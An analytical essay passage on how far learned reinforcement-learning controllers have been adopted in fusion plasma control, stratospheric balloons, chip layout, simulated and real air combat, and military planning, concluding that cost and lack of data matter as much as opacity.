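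DIII-D now uses a common framework, PACMAN, for learned controllers. Cadena 3's *Una IA logra controlar plasma de fusión más rápido que los humanos* reports that in one of PACMAN's five experiments, a model trained by trial and error took full control of the heating. According to *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025), a learned controller doesn't run if an essential measurement is missing, and lower-level software can reject a request for heating power that exceeds set limits. Another DIII-D controller, which learned from past experiments, could forecast a dangerous instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead, according to Princeton Engineering (2024). Nobody could read an explanation and decide whether to accept the controller's response in that time, so checks on these controllers have to be automatic.

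In 2026, learned control of plasma is still mainly experimental, and PID and similar controllers remain the standard on most tokamaks. Xing and colleagues tested a learned controller in more than ten experiments. In seven representative ones, it was about as accurate as the existing PID controller, typically to within 1–5 mm, and put less strain on the coils. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* describes a plan to let AI guide the control system of SPARC, a tokamak the company is building to demonstrate net energy from fusion. Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) gave late 2026 or early 2027 as the date for turning SPARC fully on.

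### Steering balloons

Learned control of balloons reached regular service sooner. Loon, a sister company of Google, provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. The balloons could move up and down but had no engine to push them sideways, so steering them meant finding a height where the wind blew the right way. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) trained a controller to do this despite forecast errors and few wind measurements.

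Loon's engineers were mainly surprised that their learned balloon controller worked. Loon's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that it wasn't clear at first whether the method was practical for long flights. To test it, the company flew two balloons over Peru in July 2019, one with the learned controller and one without. Freethink's *AI navigation system teaches itself to steer internet balloons* reports that the learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target more consistently and used less power. Loon then tested the controller on a group of balloons over the Pacific for 39 days.

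If Loon's learned controller chose the wrong height, the balloon drifted away from its users, but the controller could then try another height. Loon could also go back to its previous navigation program. Loon adopted the controller in its production system but closed in 2021. Kowatek's *How stratospheric balloons navigate the skies* attributes the closure to the cost of years of development.

### Laying out chips

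In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google applied reinforcement learning to the layout of computer chips. A modern chip contains many large blocks, mostly memory, and millions of much smaller components. The agent places the large blocks one at a time on a grid, and another program then arranges the small components around them. Only the finished layout earns a reward:

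$$R = -W - \lambda C - \gamma D$$

W is the estimated length of wire, C the congestion of the wiring and D the density of the components. The constants λ and γ set the weights of congestion and density (γ is not a discount factor here). There are 1,000! ways (a 2,568-digit number) to place 1,000 items on a grid of 1,000 cells, one per cell. The agent can't try them all, so Google trained it on earlier chips first to give it some experience before it started a new one.

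Google's researchers tested a reinforcement learning method on parts of the company's own AI chips and reported that in under six hours it produced layouts as good as human designers' or better. The published layouts looked more scattered than those of human designers, who tend to arrange memory blocks in neat rows. Dharna and colleagues count faster chip design among the successes of reinforcement learning, but specialists have disputed the claim.

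Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, mostly at the University of California San Diego, tested the method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), using the code Google had released and rebuilding missing parts of it. In their tests, human experts and simulated annealing typically did better. Simulated annealing is a much older method that makes random changes to a layout, keeps improvements and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. They also found that the reward was a poor predictor of the finished chip's quality.

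Google's researchers replied that the test had left out the training on earlier chips, used far less computing power and stopped training too early. These are serious objections, because learning from earlier chips was central to the original claim. But Google's test chips are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the original comparison. The independent tests therefore neither confirm nor fully refute the claim that the method is better than the alternatives. *Nature*, which had published the 2021 paper, attached a warning to it in 2023 and removed the warning in 2024, when the researchers added an explanatory note. Kahng retracted a favourable commentary he had written for the journal.

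Meanwhile, Google has continued to use the method. In 2024 it said that the method, by then called AlphaChip, had laid out parts of three generations of its AI chips, with the number of parts rising from 10 to 25. This shows that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but it is weaker evidence that they were better than those the best rival method would have produced.

An error at this stage does little harm, because engineers can catch it before the chip goes to the factory. They use other programs to check that signals arrive on time and that the wiring fits, and they can replace any layout that fails. They don't have to know why the agent put a memory block in an odd place, because they can measure the finished layout.

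### Fighting in the air

In August 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had trained agents to fly a simulated F-16 in close combat with guns only. The winning agent, from the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. It favoured head-on gun attacks, which US Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide.

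To score, an aircraft had to be between 500 and 3,000 feet from its opponent and point its nose almost exactly at it. If two aircraft fly towards each other at 600 miles per hour each, the distance between them shrinks by 1,760 feet per second. It falls from 3,000 to 500 feet in about 1.4 seconds, and they collide less than 0.3 seconds later unless one turns away. An agent in a simulator can devote that time to aiming, because a crash would kill nobody.

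The agent also received exact information about the opponent's position, which a real pilot doesn't have. As in the early StarCraft matches, precise control and better information may therefore have mattered more than strategy. The head-on attack was a poor strategy for a training flight, but a real enemy wouldn't be bound by training rules. Pilots had avoided it for reasons the simulation left out, but their avoidance alone doesn't show whether it would work in war.

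DARPA and the Air Force next put learned agents into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. Between December 2022 and September 2023, they made 21 test flights and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The agents started with defensive manoeuvres, then attacked. They had to follow the training rules, so they could no longer use the head-on gun attack.

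Two safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could take over, but they did not need to during the dogfights. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart, and a pilot who noticed an error then would have had almost no time to react. The limits set before the flight were therefore at least as important as the people on board. The flights are evidence that the agents could fly safely under these restrictions, but the Air Force didn't publish who won, so there is no evidence from them that the agents were better than human pilots.

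In July 2023, the Air Force Research Laboratory let learned software fly the XQ-58A, an uncrewed aircraft, for three hours. In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the defence company Helsing tested an AI agent on a Gripen E fighter. The agent manoeuvred against a distant opponent and signalled when to fire, with a safety pilot on board. All of these were test flights, so they are not evidence that a learned policy has been reliable in combat.

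### Planning a campaign

Military planning is the closest of the five cases to what Andrulis and colleagues had in mind, and researchers have made the least progress on it. The US Army Research Laboratory has trained agents in a modified version of StarCraft II. In one scenario, which army specialists helped design, the agent commands a force that must cross a dry riverbed and defeat the defenders on the other side. RAND, an American research institute, has trained agents to plan small simulated air missions against ground-based missiles.

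Battles quickly become too complicated as units are added. If each unit on a hexagonal grid can move to one of six neighbouring cells or stay where it is, a commander with ten units can choose among 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, combinations of orders each turn. In *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024), Black and Darken of the Naval Postgraduate School propose dividing the problem as an army does, with some agents setting goals and others carrying them out.

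DARPA's SCEPTER programme aims to find plans that human staff would not have thought of. It generates many plans in fast, simplified simulations, then tests the promising ones in more detailed simulations that the military already trusts. The second step can expose plans that exploit a flaw in the fast simulation, but not those that depend on a mistake both simulations share, such as a wrong assumption about when the enemy would surrender.

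Agents have learned to fight simulated opponents, mostly in small scenarios. There is no public record of a commander carrying out a campaign plan found by deep reinforcement learning, although any such use might be secret. In March 2025, the US Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, an AI system to help military staff in the Pacific and Europe with planning. The announcement, which describes language models and simulations, is evidence that commanders want AI in planning, but not that they follow superhuman strategies.

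### Where use went furthest

Organisations are probably most willing to use a learned policy when they can measure its results quickly, recover from its errors and let a simpler system take over.

| Case | When results are known | Usual consequence of an error | What can take over | Furthest documented use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip layout | Before manufacture | A rejected layout | Designers or other software | Chips in production |
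| Balloons | Within hours or days | A balloon out of position | The earlier navigation program | Regular service until Loon closed |
| Tokamaks | Within milliseconds | A lost experiment, sometimes damage | A conventional controller and fixed limits | Experiments on several machines |
| Air combat | Within seconds or minutes | In the worst case, a fatal crash | A safety pilot, if there is one | Test flights |
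| Military planning | After months, if at all | Possibly a lost war | The staff's own plan, if it isn't too late | Simulation |

The top and bottom of the table fit the expectation better than the middle does. Tokamak controllers meet the conditions about as well as balloon controllers, but most tokamaks still use PID. Favourable conditions are evidently not enough if the existing method works well and the new one is only slightly better. Air combat doesn't fit either, because learned agents have flown real aircraft even though a crash is irreversible. The Air Force made most errors recoverable by adding pilots, minimum distances and gradual tests. On the XQ-58A, it accepted a greater risk to the aircraft because nobody was on board.

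Even when results can be measured quickly, as in chip layout, people may disagree about how good a method is. Google can measure its layouts in private and decide to use them, while outsiders still dispute whether another method would have done better.

None of the three cases at the top of the table involves an opponent. Wind and plasma are hard to predict, but they don't look for weaknesses in the controller. In air combat and military planning an opponent does, and learned strategies have no documented operational use in either. The lack of an opponent might therefore explain the pattern just as well as the three conditions do, and five cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

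### Cost or opacity?

Engineers who work on these systems mostly attribute their slow adoption to problems other than opacity. Tracey and colleagues cite problems with rewards, accuracy and training time. Their simulator needed about five hours to simulate one second of plasma during training, so learning a difficult task could take weeks. At DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues had to tie each controller to one arrangement of the coils' wiring. Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) reports that most learning-based tools for fusion machines have been stand-alone demonstrations, the problem PACMAN is meant to solve.

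A lack of data is another obstacle. Degrave and colleagues considered using records of past experiments on TCV, but a new plasma shape has few records or none. Collecting them by trial and error is expensive and risky, as explained in 新浪科技's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器* (2026), which describes a benchmark for assessing plasma controllers without a real machine. Loon closed even though it had a working controller. These cases suggest that better explanations alone would not have brought these methods into wide use.

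Opacity may account for some of the engineering work these systems need. If engineers could read from a network how it would respond to stronger heating, they might need fewer experiments. Much of the work on the X-62A went into showing that agents whose decisions nobody could fully predict would still fly safely, and part of that work was needed because the policy was not understood.

The engineers' accounts also come from fields where people could use a policy without understanding it because they could measure what it did, so they offer little evidence about fields where nobody can. If training were free, tokamak researchers would probably use learned controllers more often. A general would only get more strange campaign plans, and would still have to decide whether to trust the simulator that produced them.
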